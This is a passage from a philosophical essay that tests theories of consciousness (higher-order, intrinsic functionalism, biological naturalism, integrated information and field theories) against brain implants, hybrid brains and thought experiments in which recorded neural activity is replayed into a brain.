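The speech decoder is a more interesting case for these theories because it is built to represent what T15's brain is doing. On Lau's version, as Schwitzgebel describes it, a sensory representation becomes conscious when a mechanism classifies it as signal rather than noise and makes it available for further thought. The decoder also separates signal from noise and passes on the result. But a neurologist reading a brain scan represents the patient's brain too, and that doesn't make any of the patient's states conscious. The monitoring presumably has to happen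 within the system that has the state, so the answer again depends on where that system's boundary lies. Lau also requires an effect on a "narrative system capable of causal reasoning", and a component that only picks likely words is a poor candidate for such a system.

Whether the decoder monitors *itself* is a separate question. Any computer that reads its own memory represents its own processing in some sense. If that were enough for consciousness, most computers would already be conscious, including the one that runs the decoder. Schwitzgebel calls this the problem of minimal instantiation. Higher-order theorists can require a richer kind of self-representation or accept that consciousness is far more common than we thought.

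In case B the user does her own monitoring, and the device supplies only the visual state she monitors. On Richard Brown's version, however, a higher-order representation can produce an experience even if the state it represents doesn't exist. A future implant might then make someone see a light by stimulating the areas that do the monitoring, without unusual activity in her visual cortex.

The memory prosthesis's predictive model also represents part of a brain, but Axel Cleeremans's version of the theory demands much more. He thinks a system becomes conscious by learning to redescribe its own workings so that it can predict what its actions will do, especially among other agents. Predicting the next spikes in the hippocampus falls far short of that. The patient meets Cleeremans's requirement, but she already met it before the operation.

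### Organisation that doesn't depend on an observer

These verdicts all depend on how someone describes the device, and Putnam's argument shows what can go wrong when people are free to describe a system as they like. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) try to specify the organisation that a system has whether or not anyone describes it. They require that this organisation stay the same if someone renames the system's variables, just as a triangle keeps its angles if someone swaps the axes of the graph. They also require that it consist of parts that constrain one another, so that interfering with one changes what the others do next.

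The first condition deals with the AND/OR circuit. Its output is high only when both inputs are high, whether we label it "AND" or "OR." Likewise, the threshold an engineer sets for counting spikes doesn't affect whether a neuron fires.

In their follow-up paper, Kanai and Ma illustrate the second condition with a machine that has two registers, *x* and *y*, each holding a 0 or a 1. With *u* as the input, the registers change at each step as follows:

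*x*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*)

*y*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) ⊕ *u*(*t*)

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is *x*. If both registers start at 0 and the input is a single 1 followed by 0s, the 1 passes back and forth between the registers forever and appears in the output every second step.

An engineer could get the same outputs from a table that lists the right output for every history of inputs or, for a limited number of steps, from a long chain of parts that each act only once. Nobody could distinguish the three machines by their inputs and outputs. But holding *y* at 0 for two steps in the original machine makes the circulating 1 disappear. The chain has no single part to hold, since a different part plays *y*'s role at every step, and a plain table has nothing that corresponds to *y*.

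Kanai and Ma count two systems as having the same organisation only if they match under interference of this kind as well as in their outputs. They argue that if consciousness depends on such organisation, any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain, including a hybrid, is conscious in the same way. If the loops matter to consciousness, the chip in case D would have to contain the right ones, but Kanai and Ma leave open whether they matter.

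Bishop and Nasuto accept that each system's causal organisation is its own, but one of their two objections is that "the right organisation" is a category, and somebody has to decide which systems belong in it. This objection would also count against their own view that a conscious system must maintain itself through metabolism. Metabolism is also a category that somebody has to apply, yet they don't conclude that it exists only for observers.

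Ma and Kanai admit a more serious difficulty, which is that their conditions apply only after a theorist has drawn a boundary around the system, chosen the variables and decided which kinds of interference to consider. They reply that these choices, unlike labels, can be mistaken, because a bad choice leads theorists to predict effects that experiments don't find. This reply is reasonable for a circuit or a brain area, but it helps less with a hybrid, because "T15" and "T15 with his decoder" may both accurately describe real systems, and experiments could support the predictions made from each. The conditions also don't select a single grain. Integrated information theory does this by counting only the grain with the most integrated information, but Ma and Kanai have not adopted a rule of this kind. Their proposal therefore makes functionalism less arbitrary but doesn't yet settle how to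 classify a hybrid.

Bishop and Nasuto's other objection is that two systems could share all of this organisation and still differ in a way that matters, because only one of them keeps itself alive. They argue that an organism has something at stake in what happens to it, and that a description of causes and effects leaves this out. Kanai and Ma would include any relevant biological process in the description of the organisation, then ask whether another material could play the same part. Bishop and Nasuto think only a self-maintaining, metabolising process could play it.

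## How biological theories classify interfaces and hybrids

Bishop and Nasuto's demand for metabolism is a strict version of biological naturalism. They argue that living neurons inside a computational system are not enough to give it a mind, because the system as a whole would have to sustain itself. Other biological naturalists have weaker or different requirements. A brain with a chip in it might keep some of the properties they propose and lose others.

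### Searle: what brains cause

John Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" (quoted in Hildt 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*). His best-known argument, from 1980, imagines a man in a room who speaks no Chinese but follows a rulebook that matches Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His written answers convince people outside that he understands the language. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man runs the program without understanding Chinese.

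Searle held that brains cause conscious states through their neurobiology, and that any other conscious system would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He left open whether something other than neurons could have those powers. He thought it was an empirical question whether Martians with brains made of another material could have minds, like the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

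Searle never identified which of the brain's causal powers produce consciousness. Neurons release glutamate, use oxygen and show up on brain scans, and presumably not all of this matters to consciousness. A surgeon who wanted to preserve a patient's experience would therefore learn little from being told to preserve the brain's causal powers. A functionalist could even accept this advice and add that the powers that matter are those that fill the right functional role.

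### Seth: staying alive

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. On this view, we experience the guess. Seth extends the theory to signals from inside the body. The brain's predictions about these signals help keep things like blood pressure within survivable limits, and Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad.

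Single cells also maintain themselves. Some spikes, for example, may help protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, such a spike both signals to other neurons and helps keep the cell alive, and a chip that copied the signal would not reproduce this self-maintenance.

An autopoietic system, such as a cell, continually regenerates its own parts and boundary. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself. Seth is drawn to a strong view that consciousness depends on material that is living in this autopoietic sense. He also describes a weaker view that it depends on features, such as electric fields or fine timing, that perhaps only living systems can combine in the right way. Neither view requires carbon. Seth accepts that his case "may well be wrong".

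In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth that biology matters but thinks Seth should not rest the case on prediction. His example is a male funnel-web spider, who could stay in his den for decades and meet few surprises but would never mate. Natural selection favours males that risk leaving, so the purpose of action can't just be to make sensory signals predictable. This weakens Seth's argument considerably, because he uses prediction to connect what brains do in perception with what every cell does to survive. Without that connection, we mainly know that both happen in the same tissue.

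### Block: role and realizer

Ned Block asks whether consciousness depends on a role or on its realizer, a distinction he explains with fragility in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). The role is the disposition to break when hit, and the realizer is the physical structure that makes the thing break. A wine glass and a dry biscuit break for different physical reasons, but both are really fragile, and neither only simulates fragility. Functionalists think that pain is also a role, so things with different physical structures could really be in pain.

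Extending the example shows why Block is unsure. Suppose the only fragile things we had ever found were wine glasses, and they all rang when tapped. We might wonder whether ringing goes with being fragile or with being glass. We couldn't find out by tapping more wine glasses; we would need to tap something fragile that isn't glass, such as a biscuit. With consciousness, we have only living brains to examine, and nothing that works the same way but is made of something else.

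Block calls the mechanisms that might matter for consciousness "subcomputational", because they lie below the level at which we describe a computation. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) illustrates this with an AND gate, which an engineer can build from an electrical circuit or from water pipes. The two gates do the same computation and differ only subcomputationally.

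One of Block's candidates is the constant switching between electrical and chemical signalling at synapses. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that this explains much. A purely chemical brain would probably be slow, and a purely electrical one might struggle to rewire itself through experience, so any complex nervous system might end up using both. That would explain why brains switch between the two, but it gives no reason to expect the switching to produce conscious experience.

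*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) raises a different difficulty. A realizer seems to fill a finer-grained role of its own, so the supposedly subcomputational processes may be computations too. Block could call them computations without giving up his view, because if consciousness needed something like the chemistry of a synapse, an ordinary chip would still lack it. But he still has to give a reason to think that consciousness does need it.

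### Milinkovic and Aru: computation that can't leave its material

On an ordinary computer, a standard set of instructions separates the program from the circuits. The program will run on any machine that accepts those instructions, so programmers can ignore what the transistors are doing. Milinkovic and Aru argue in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* that brains compute but have no such layer, a position they call biological computationalism.

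Milinkovic and Aru point out that brains mix discrete spikes with continuous processes. Some neurons never spike and instead pass on smoothly varying voltages, which can carry more information per second while using less energy. Groups of neurons also generate electric fields that make nearby cells slightly more or less likely to fire, even where no synapse connects them. A brain's levels are also hard to separate, because the activity of large populations of neurons and events inside single cells depend on each other. Milinkovic and Aru attribute this to metabolism, arguing that a brain has too little energy to run separate machinery at each level, so it uses the same processes at several levels at once.

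Milinkovic and his collaborators measured how tightly large-scale brain activity depends on small-scale activity. The dependence was stronger in wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Ketamine sometimes preserved or even increased it, which makes some sense because people often report vivid, dreamlike experiences on the drug. But the dependence was also weaker in REM sleep, when dreams are usually most vivid. This is hard to explain if the measure tracks phenomenal consciousness and not just wakefulness.

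Milinkovic and Aru regard the three features as at most necessary for consciousness, and they do not rule out synthetic consciousness. Researchers seeking it would look for "the right kind of computing matter" (Research in Estonia, 2026). Chandaria and colleagues list biological computationalism among functionalist theories, because a system with a different chemistry could in principle compute in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not yet shown why these features should count as part of consciousness itself. The features might only be how living brains implement it.

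### Godfrey-Smith: patterns across the whole brain

Godfrey-Smith himself conjectures that felt experience depends on having both of two features of nervous systems. Neurons affect particular other neurons through synapses, and their activity also produces large-scale rhythms, the "brain waves" that electrodes on the scalp pick up. These rhythms depend partly on movements of ions too weak to set off a spike.

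Some of his evidence comes from an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but when the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies attended to it more. A faster brain rhythm, of 20 to 30 cycles per second, then synchronized with the smaller object's flicker. This links the rhythm to attention, although attention may be possible without experience.

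Godfrey-Smith also sees a resemblance between such rhythms and experience. At any moment we attend to one thing, while other sights and sounds, our mood and our tiredness affect the experience as a whole. A brain-wide pattern that every sense can disturb would be like this too. Block has replied that if these rhythms matter so much, the constant flicker of electric lights should noticeably disturb our experience. Godfrey-Smith grants that this is a good question.

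He thinks a conscious system would need physical patterns of the right kind, which a program that only modelled the rhythms on ordinary hardware would not have. He does not think the system must be alive.

### The three working implants

These authors say little about implants, so what follows mostly applies their positions for them.

All five positions imply that the speech decoder in case A has no experience. For Searle it is close to a real Chinese room, since it turns signals into probable words without understanding any of them. It does nothing to keep itself alive, which Seth would require, and it lacks the chemical signalling that Block considers important. Milinkovic and Aru could point out that its program would run just as well on another computer, and Godfrey-Smith could add that its processor has no brain-like rhythms. Moving the decoder inside T15's skull would change none of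 this. T15's own brain has all the properties that the decoder lacks.

The visual implant in case B passes current into living cortex, which does the remaining processing. All five views can therefore accept that the user sees phosphenes, though they suggest different explanations of why she sees one pulse and misses another. On Godfrey-Smith's view, a pulse should be visible only if it disturbs a large-scale pattern. On Block's candidate view, researchers would examine the chemical signalling that the pulse sets off, and Milinkovic and Aru would also examine how the current changes the electric field around the cells. On Seth's view, what she sees is her brain's best guess about the cause of the activity, so training might change how a phosphene looks even if the pulses stayed the same. Searle's position gives no specific prediction until neurobiologists find out which causal powers matter.

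The memory prosthesis in case C computes a step between two living areas of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. None of the five positions attributes experience to its processor. They also give little reason to doubt that the patient has experiences, because the device adds a route from CA3 to CA1 and leaves the natural synapses in place. Seth could regard it as help for a living system, rather like a pacemaker.

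The prosthesis is harder for Milinkovic and Aru to explain, because it uses a model of when neurons spike that leaves out the smoothly varying voltages and electric fields they consider inseparable from the brain's computation. Patients still did better on the memory tests, so a description at one level can evidently capture enough of what the hippocampus does to help it form a memory. Milinkovic and Aru could reply, correctly, that the pulses worked only because living cells in CA1 supplied everything the model left out. They could not give this reply if a device replaced CA1 as well.

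### How much tissue, and where?

For more ambitious hybrids, a biological theory would have to state how much living tissue a system needs to be conscious. Godfrey-Smith comes closest to discussing this. He thinks hybrid systems may soon raise practical problems "when they have enough on the neural side", but he doesn't say how much is enough. He considers flies, which have about 200,000 neurons, serious candidates for consciousness. A human brain with nine-tenths of its neurons replaced would still have about 43,000 times as many living neurons as a fly. He also expects no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, so on his view there may be no exact amount.

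Which neurons a chip replaces probably matters more than how many. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of a person's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. A theory of hybrids should therefore identify which areas a chip could replace without affecting experience. Metabolism can't distinguish these areas, because neurons metabolise in every part of the brain. Nor can switching between electrical and chemical signals, which happens in the cerebellum too. Milinkovic and Aru's measure and Godfrey-Smith's rhythms do vary between brain states, which might eventually help, but neither has produced a map of the areas that matter for experience.

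Seth's position also leaves unclear what has to maintain itself. If living cells are enough, a culture of neurons on a chip already meets the condition. Bishop and Nasuto require the whole system to maintain itself, which excludes the culture. But a patient who depends on a ventilator and a dialysis machine may be awake, so a conscious system can evidently rely on parts that do not maintain themselves. Someone who thinks consciousness is compatible with a ventilator but not with the cortical chip needs to explain why a machine can take over breathing but not a step in perception.

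These theories also don't settle whether a non-living part may carry signals between living ones. Suppose a disease has cut the fibres between two areas of cortex, and a chip now detects each spike on one side and triggers a matching spike on the other. The chip seems harmless, since both areas are alive and a healthy axon also carries spikes over long distances without any chemical synapse. But if the chip replaced the synapses at the end of the axon as well, signals would cross the gap with no chemical step. Some neurons in healthy brains already connect this way, through channels that pass current directly from cell to cell. For his candidate to exclude the chip, Block would therefore have to say what proportion of connections must be chemical, or which ones. For Godfrey-Smith, the answer might depend on whether the two areas could still share a rhythm. Milinkovic and Aru would worry that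 the chip passes on spikes but leaves out the continuous activity around them.

*Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as one reason to doubt that we can place convincing limits on what could be conscious. Not knowing where a limit lies is poor evidence that there isn't one, but it does mean that biological naturalism can't yet classify most of the hybrids that people argue about.

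### Dung's objection

The essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports a commentary in which the philosopher Leonard Dung reduces Seth's case to a simple form:

1. There is some feature that only living systems can have.
2. That feature is necessary for consciousness.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

Dung thinks that Seth gives no good reason to accept the second premise for any of the features he discusses. In another commentary, Matthias Michel observes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also regulate themselves in the way Seth describes, and that we keep digesting, breathing and fighting infections while unconscious. David Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, asks why it should matter that animals consist of cells that regenerate.

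Seth can answer part of this. He claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, so unconscious yeast is not a counterexample. Something necessary for consciousness can also stay the same when consciousness comes and goes, as the brain's blood supply does in dreamless sleep. But we have independent evidence that the brain needs blood, since people faint without it. We have no comparable evidence for self-maintenance, because nobody has stopped a brain's cells from maintaining themselves while keeping its other activity normal.

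The first premise has problems too. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, notes that engineers already use predictive processing and are building hardware that works in continuous time. If a biological naturalist chooses a feature like these, suitably designed machines will qualify. If she keeps switching to whatever machines can't yet do, her theory only tracks the current limits of engineering. Seth would probably accept that suitably designed machines qualify, since he allows that a machine could be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive. Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what conscious organisms have in common. This avoids the dilemma, but it means we couldn't tell from any blueprint whether a hybrid was conscious.

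### Two flavours, and aliens

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. On the first, consciousness requires some broad ability or kind of organisation that ordinary computers can't achieve. On the second, a computer could match a conscious animal in all its broad abilities and still lack experience, because experience requires some fine-grained process that the computer doesn't have. He reads Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view, Searle as possibly holding the second, and Block as exploring both.

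The first flavour gives little reason to worry about a hybrid that works normally. If a patient with a cortical chip talks, learns and plans as she did before, the chip has evidently not taken away any broad ability. Only the second flavour implies that her experience might have changed anyway, and Schwitzgebel raises two challenges to it.

One argument concerns sophisticated aliens, which have plausibly evolved elsewhere out of many different materials. It would be a remarkable coincidence if only we, or we and a few others, were conscious while the rest merely behaved as if they were. But once we accept that some other materials can support consciousness, a biological naturalist has to explain why silicon chips can't. Seth can reply, as with the aliens in pain, that these aliens are presumably alive and chips aren't. The argument is a bigger problem for Block's candidate, since alien brains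 might not switch between electricity and chemistry. It also works better for whole creatures than for hybrids, because an alien's brain evolved as a unit and so is little evidence of what happens when a surgeon joins two very different materials.

Schwitzgebel also objects that the second flavour makes consciousness oddly irrelevant to psychology. Two systems could learn, use language, represent themselves and cooperate equally well, yet only one would have any experience. He does not rule this out, but he wants an argument for it. A biological naturalist might reply that consciousness plays an important role in human psychology even if a machine could do the same things by other means, just as feathers help birds fly although aeroplanes have none. This is a fair reply to the charge of irrelevance, but it does not provide the argument Schwitzgebel wants, because it does not show that the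 machine lacks experience.

### Could anyone find out?

Klatzmann and Doerig sort versions of biological naturalism by whether they are testable. According to what they call Type A, a non-biological system could process information just as a brain does and still not be conscious. According to Type B, biology matters because it enables kinds of information processing that nothing else can carry out.

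To argue against Type A, Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a version of case D in which the chip replaces a part of the brain crucial for consciousness and processes information exactly as the tissue did. The patient would speak and behave just as she would have before. Type A implies that her experience has changed or disappeared, but scientists study consciousness through reports and other behaviour, and those would be the same. Klatzmann and Doerig think this problem has already begun to arise with visual implants. They argue that a Type A theorist must always doubt a blind patient's report of phosphenes, because the implant isn't biological.

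That last step goes too far, because the implant stimulates the visual cortex without replacing any of it. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living cortex therefore has no special reason to doubt the patient. They would have one only if a device took over the function of tissue that experience depends on.

The imagined chip is harder to deal with. Klatzmann and Doerig concede that Type A could be true even if it is untestable. A Type A theorist can add that a functionalist who believes the patient is still conscious relies on the patient's reports, which by hypothesis would be the same whether or not the patient was conscious. So the chip counts against Type A as a scientific theory but doesn't support functionalism.

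Evidence could support Type B theories, but Klatzmann and Doerig say their proponents must show both that a feature is unique to biology and that it matters to consciousness. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, the branches that receive input, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. For continuous dynamics, the missing evidence is that they matter to consciousness. A digital model of a chaotic system soon diverges from the original, but weather models still capture a hurricane's size and structure. Proponents therefore need a further argument that a digital approximation would lose whatever matters to experience. A Type B theory that named its feature would also make a prediction about hybrids. If a surgeon replaced tissue with a part that lacked the feature, the patient's reports or abilities should change.

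## Playing recorded activity back into the same brain

In case F, recorded activity is replayed into the whole brain. All the living tissue remains, but the neurons no longer drive one another, whereas the chip in case D keeps the brain's organisation and removes some of its living tissue. The person in case F should have the same experience again if experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, but not if it depends on neurons acting on each other.

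### Zuboff's divided brain

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain* (1981), tells of a rich young man whose body is rotting except for his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain into a bath of nutrients and use electrodes to produce the patterns of firing that go with pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in two.

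The friends think of joining the halves with wires, but the signals would arrive slightly late, so they fit each half with a programmed "impulse cartridge" that delivers the impulses the other half would have sent, at exactly the right moments. Each half now fires as it would in a whole brain, though neither affects the other. The friends then realise that they can keep the halves in separate laboratories and even run them on different days.

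Each time, a colleague called Cassander objects that the halves may have to be close together, affect each other, or fire at the same time for there to be one whole experience. The others reply that neither half could register the difference, and that the brain would still report having fun if it had a mouth attached. They are right about the report, but the brain would give it whether or not the experience was still there, so it is no evidence that the experience remains.

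Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath and attendant. One attendant, Spoilar, realises that neurons of the same type are interchangeable. If order and timing don't matter either, one firing of one neuron of each type would be enough for every possible experience, and such firings happen in everyone's head all the time. But then Spoilar's own beliefs about brains could come from scattered, unrelated firings, so he has no reason to trust them. He concludes that Cassander must have been right to some extent, though the story doesn't show which of the conditions matters.

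Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who edited the anthology in which the story appeared, compare this reasoning to arguing that publishers need only print the alphabet once. That would produce every letter but no books, because a book depends on how its letters are arranged. Their comparison is a good answer to the end of the story, but it doesn't address the first cartridges, which preserve the timing of every firing and remove only the influence of one half on the other.

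### Clamping a neuron

Gidon and colleagues rebuild the story from techniques that neuroscientists already use on single cells and small networks, mainly the voltage clamp. An ordinary stimulating electrode adds current to a neuron's existing activity, but a voltage clamp controls the neuron's voltage. The researcher chooses a "command" voltage, and an amplifier continuously compares it with the neuron's actual voltage and injects the current needed to remove the difference.

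The command can be a recorded spike. Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues played one back at a squid's giant synapse, and the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original spike. Signals from other neurons still reach a clamped cell, but they can't change the voltage where the clamp holds it, so they no longer affect whether the cell fires.

In the thought experiment, a participant presses a button when she sees a green light, while a device records every spike in her brain. Gidon and colleagues ask the reader to assume that spikes cause conscious experience and to see whether that assumption holds through three steps.

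### Three steps

In Step 1, the device clamps the cell body of every neuron and plays the recording back. The neurons that control the participant's finger fire too, so she presses the button. Her press looks like a report of seeing green, but the device would have caused it whatever she was experiencing.

Anyone who says she does not see green during the playback has to reject the assumption that spikes are enough for experience, because all the spikes are there. They also have to say what else experience needs, and accept that a brain can fire identically on two occasions and be conscious on only one. If she does see green, then it makes no difference to her experience whether neurons cause one another to fire.

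In Step 2, the researchers disconnect the neurons. They have replaced the receptors at the participant's synapses with versions that light can block. When they switch the light on, neurotransmitter still crosses each synapse and binds to its receptors, but no current flows into the next cell. They leave the connections to the spinal cord open, so the participant presses the button again. Since the clamp was already overriding every synapse, the neurons fire exactly as they did in Step 1.

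Someone who said "yes" to Step 1 and now says "no" must think that synapses contribute something to experience besides making neurons fire. Block's candidate, the switching between chemical and electrical signals, would fit, since the light stops half of this switching. Answering "yes" both times means accepting that a brain can be conscious when none of its neurons can communicate.

In Step 3, surgeons cut out the visual cortex and keep it alive, as laboratories already do for a day or two with tissue from epilepsy operations. The device keeps replaying the recording into both parts, first with the visual cortex left in place and then with it somewhere else. A reader who says "no" after the cut has to explain why cutting the tissue matters when blocking every synapse did not. One who says "no" only after the move must think that distance matters, and might then wonder whether people with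 larger brains are conscious in a different way. A reader who still says "yes" has no obvious reason to change that answer if the surgeons keep cutting until every neuron is separate, which would mean that the scattered neurons together see green. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same team, calls this outcome a *reductio ad absurdum*, an absurd result that counts against the assumption behind it.

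An obvious objection is that spikes are not all that matters for consciousness. Gidon and colleagues reply that the device could also record and replay calcium levels, the release of neurotransmitter or the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the same questions would arise. This reply works for anything that happens inside a cell. But one neuron *making* another fire is a relation between two cells, and no device can replay it, because during a replay the device causes the firing. The argument therefore challenges theories that locate consciousness in what each cell does much more than theories that locate it in how cells affect each other.

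Step 2 also changes activity in the dendrites, even though the spikes stay identical. The clamp sits at the cell body, so in Step 1 signals from other neurons still produce small local currents in the dendrites. Blocking the synapses in Step 2 stops most of these currents. Readers who change their answer at Step 2 can point to this physical difference, but they still have to explain why it matters to experience.

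### Verdicts by theory

Gidon and colleagues ask at which step, if any, each theory implies that the participant loses consciousness. One of the theories is their own, dendritic integration theory, which concerns large cells in the cortex. These cells receive signals from higher brain areas on their upper dendrites and combine them with other input lower down. Anaesthetics disrupt the link between the two inputs, and according to the theory, consciousness depends on that link. The last column of the table gives objections that a defender of each theory could raise. Most are inferences from the theories, not published replies.

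| Theory | Verdict that Gidon and colleagues assign | Their reason | Where a defender could dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's early theory | Conscious throughout | Certain neurons cause experience by firing, and they still fire | The claim may hold only in a brain that otherwise works normally |
| Recurrent processing | Conscious throughout | Feedback between areas makes neurons fire, and the replay does that too | Feedback *is* one area's influence on another, which the clamp removes |
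| Global workspace | Compatible with consciousness throughout | The pattern of activity during a broadcast can recur | Clamped areas cannot use what they receive, so nothing is available to them |
| Higher-order theories | Compatible with consciousness throughout | The higher-order activity can recur | That activity no longer depends on the state it is supposed to represent |
| Dendritic integration | No verdict | The theory leaves open whether the dendrites' influence matters or only the firing it produces | If the influence matters, the clamp resembles an anaesthetic and Step 1 ends experience |
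| Electromagnetic field theories | Conscious in Steps 1 and 2, perhaps not in Step 3 | Moving tissue changes the brain's field | The field may change at Step 2 or lose its influence at Step 1 |
| Integrated information theory | Unconscious from Step 1 | The clamp stops neurons from affecting one another | Parts smaller than a neuron still interact, so some Φ may remain |
| Searle's biological naturalism | No verdict | Searle never identified the causal powers that matter; if they lie in spikes travelling along axons, Step 1 preserves them | The powers may include neurons making each other fire |

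Gidon and colleagues' verdict on global workspace theory is doubtful. They admit that workspace theorists might be more sceptical of Steps 2 and 3, but they find nothing in the theory that rules out a disconnected or scattered conscious brain. Yet a workspace makes a content available to memory, speech and planning, which means that those processes can use it. Under the clamp, the recording fixes everything they do. A functionalist who answers "no" at Step 1 is applying the ordinary functionalist idea that a state depends on its causal role. Gidon and colleagues worry that theorists will add a causal requirement just to avoid conscious scattered brains. That worry seems fair for a theory that refers only to firing, but not for one that already defines mental states by their causes and effects.

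Crick and Koch's theory is difficult to apply here because of how neuroscientists define a neural correlate of consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, define it as the smallest set of neural mechanisms sufficient for an experience "under constant background conditions". Clamping the whole brain hardly keeps the background constant. Koch also probably no longer defends the early theory, since the 2015 paper argues for IIT, which implies the opposite conclusion.

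IIT reaches that verdict by distinguishing inactive neurons from inactivated ones. Tononi and Koch argue that a silent neuron contributes to consciousness as long as it could have fired, because its silence still makes some past and future states of the brain more likely than others. A neuron that a drug prevents from firing is just as silent but contributes nothing. A clamped neuron is much like the drugged one, except that it is active. In the same paper, Tononi and Koch also claim that triggering the neural correlate of an experience with magnetic pulses or light will produce the experience. The two claims are consistent if the stimulation leaves neurons free to affect each other afterwards, as it does in the mouse experiments that reactivated groups of cells.

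Field theorists disagree about whether consciousness affects the brain. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* summarises Susan Pockett's theory, on which consciousness goes with spatial patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field and has no effect on anything. On this theory, if the replay recreates the field, it should recreate the experience. But McFadden argues in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* that the field also acts back on channels in the neurons' membranes and helps to trigger spikes. According to *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, he thinks conscious decisions reach the muscles through this influence. The clamp would cancel the influence at Step 1. The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* describes the feedback loop between field and neurons as the possible physical basis of consciousness on McFadden's theory. On that reading,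 the participant stops seeing green as soon as the replay begins.

Even on Pockett's theory, Step 2 may not be harmless, because currents at synapses contribute to the field. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* explains that the fields of neurons that fire in synchrony reinforce each other, while those of neurons that fire out of step tend to cancel. Step 3 is worse than Step 2 because neurons in distant laboratories could fire in perfect synchrony without their fields overlapping enough to reinforce or cancel each other.

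Gidon and colleagues also consider Semir Zeki's theory that colour, motion and other features each produce a "micro-consciousness" in their own part of the cortex before they combine. If Zeki is right, the removed visual cortex might be conscious of green by itself after Step 3. That would not imply that the participant was experiencing green.

### Hearts, stomachs and conversations

Searle pointed out that a simulated stomach digests nothing. Gidon and colleagues observe that a replay is different, because it takes place in the original organ. If a device made every muscle cell in a heart repeat its recorded activity, the heart would pump blood, and a stomach would likewise digest food if its muscles and glands repeated theirs. They ask why replay should work for these organs and fail for the brain.

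One answer is that replay would remove less of the interaction between cells in a heart than in a brain. Heart cells normally trigger their neighbours electrically, and the clamp would replace that. But the cells would still pull on each other and squeeze the blood, which is what pumping consists of. In the brain, electrical and chemical signals make up most of the interaction between cells, so a replay that overrides them would leave much less intact.

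The heart equivalent of Step 3 would be to take the heart apart, put each cell in its own dish and replay the recording. Every cell would twitch at the right moment, but no blood would move. So the comparison with the heart supports "yes" at Step 1 but not at Step 3, where the brain's cells are scattered. If anything, it favours the field theorists, who think the physical arrangement of the parts matters.

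Pumping is also an effect that a heart has on something else. The replayed brain still has effects like that, since it moves the participant's finger. Nobody knows whether experience is a further product of neural activity, as the finger movement is, or consists in the neurons' responses to one another. A conversation, for example, does consist in interaction. If someone records both ends of a telephone call and plays each end in a separate empty room, with the timing exactly right, every word occurs again but no one is having a conversation.

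David Chalmers's work suggests a general version of this reply. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* he argues that having a mind is an "organizational invariant", meaning that any system with the same pattern of causal interaction among its parts has the same mental properties, whatever the parts are made of. Digestion is different, because metal parts could copy a stomach's pattern of interactions without digesting anything, while a real stomach under replay loses much of that pattern and still digests. If Chalmers is right about minds, a circuit with the right interactions would be conscious, but a living brain under forced replay would not.

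This explains why the brain might differ from the heart, but doesn't show that it does. A biological naturalist will reject Chalmers's premise. The reply also raises a problem for neuroscience, which mostly looks for the basis of consciousness by comparing neural activity when people do and don't perceive something. If the reply is correct, a complete record of that activity could still leave out that basis.

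### A defence of "yes"

An independent researcher, Edgar Muniz, in *Spike-Pattern Sufficiency for Manifest Consciousness*, argues that the spikes are enough, however they come about. His argument covers "manifest" consciousness, the kind that makes a difference to what people do or report:

1. Conscious experience helps to cause people's reports of it.
2. A brain can affect behaviour only through which neurons fire and when.
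3. So the pattern of spikes leading up to a report is enough for the experience that the person reports.

The second premise is plausible. To refute it, Muniz says, someone would have to change a person's behaviour while keeping every relevant spike within about 0.15 milliseconds of its original time, and he knows of no such case. He adds that if consciousness depended on how the spikes arose, no one could ever report the difference.

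But the conclusion doesn't follow. A phone caller can affect the listener only through the sound from the receiver, and a recording can make the same sound with nobody calling. Similarly, experience might consist in neurons acting on each other, and might cause honest reports by causing spikes. A device could then produce the same spikes without the experience. Muniz is right that the participant couldn't report a difference under replay, but that is because the set-up fixes everything she does in advance.

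### Intuitions and later versions

*How much can we change the causality of the brain*, a blog post, reports an informal Twitter poll in which the neuroscientist Anna Schapiro asked about a similar case. A device records your neurons for 30 seconds while you wave at yourself in a mirror, then forces them to fire in the same way. About 70% of respondents thought you would have the experience again. The figure was 28% if the synapses were blocked, 24% if the neurons were divided among laboratories around the world, and 11% if a mix-up over time zones scrambled the order of firing.

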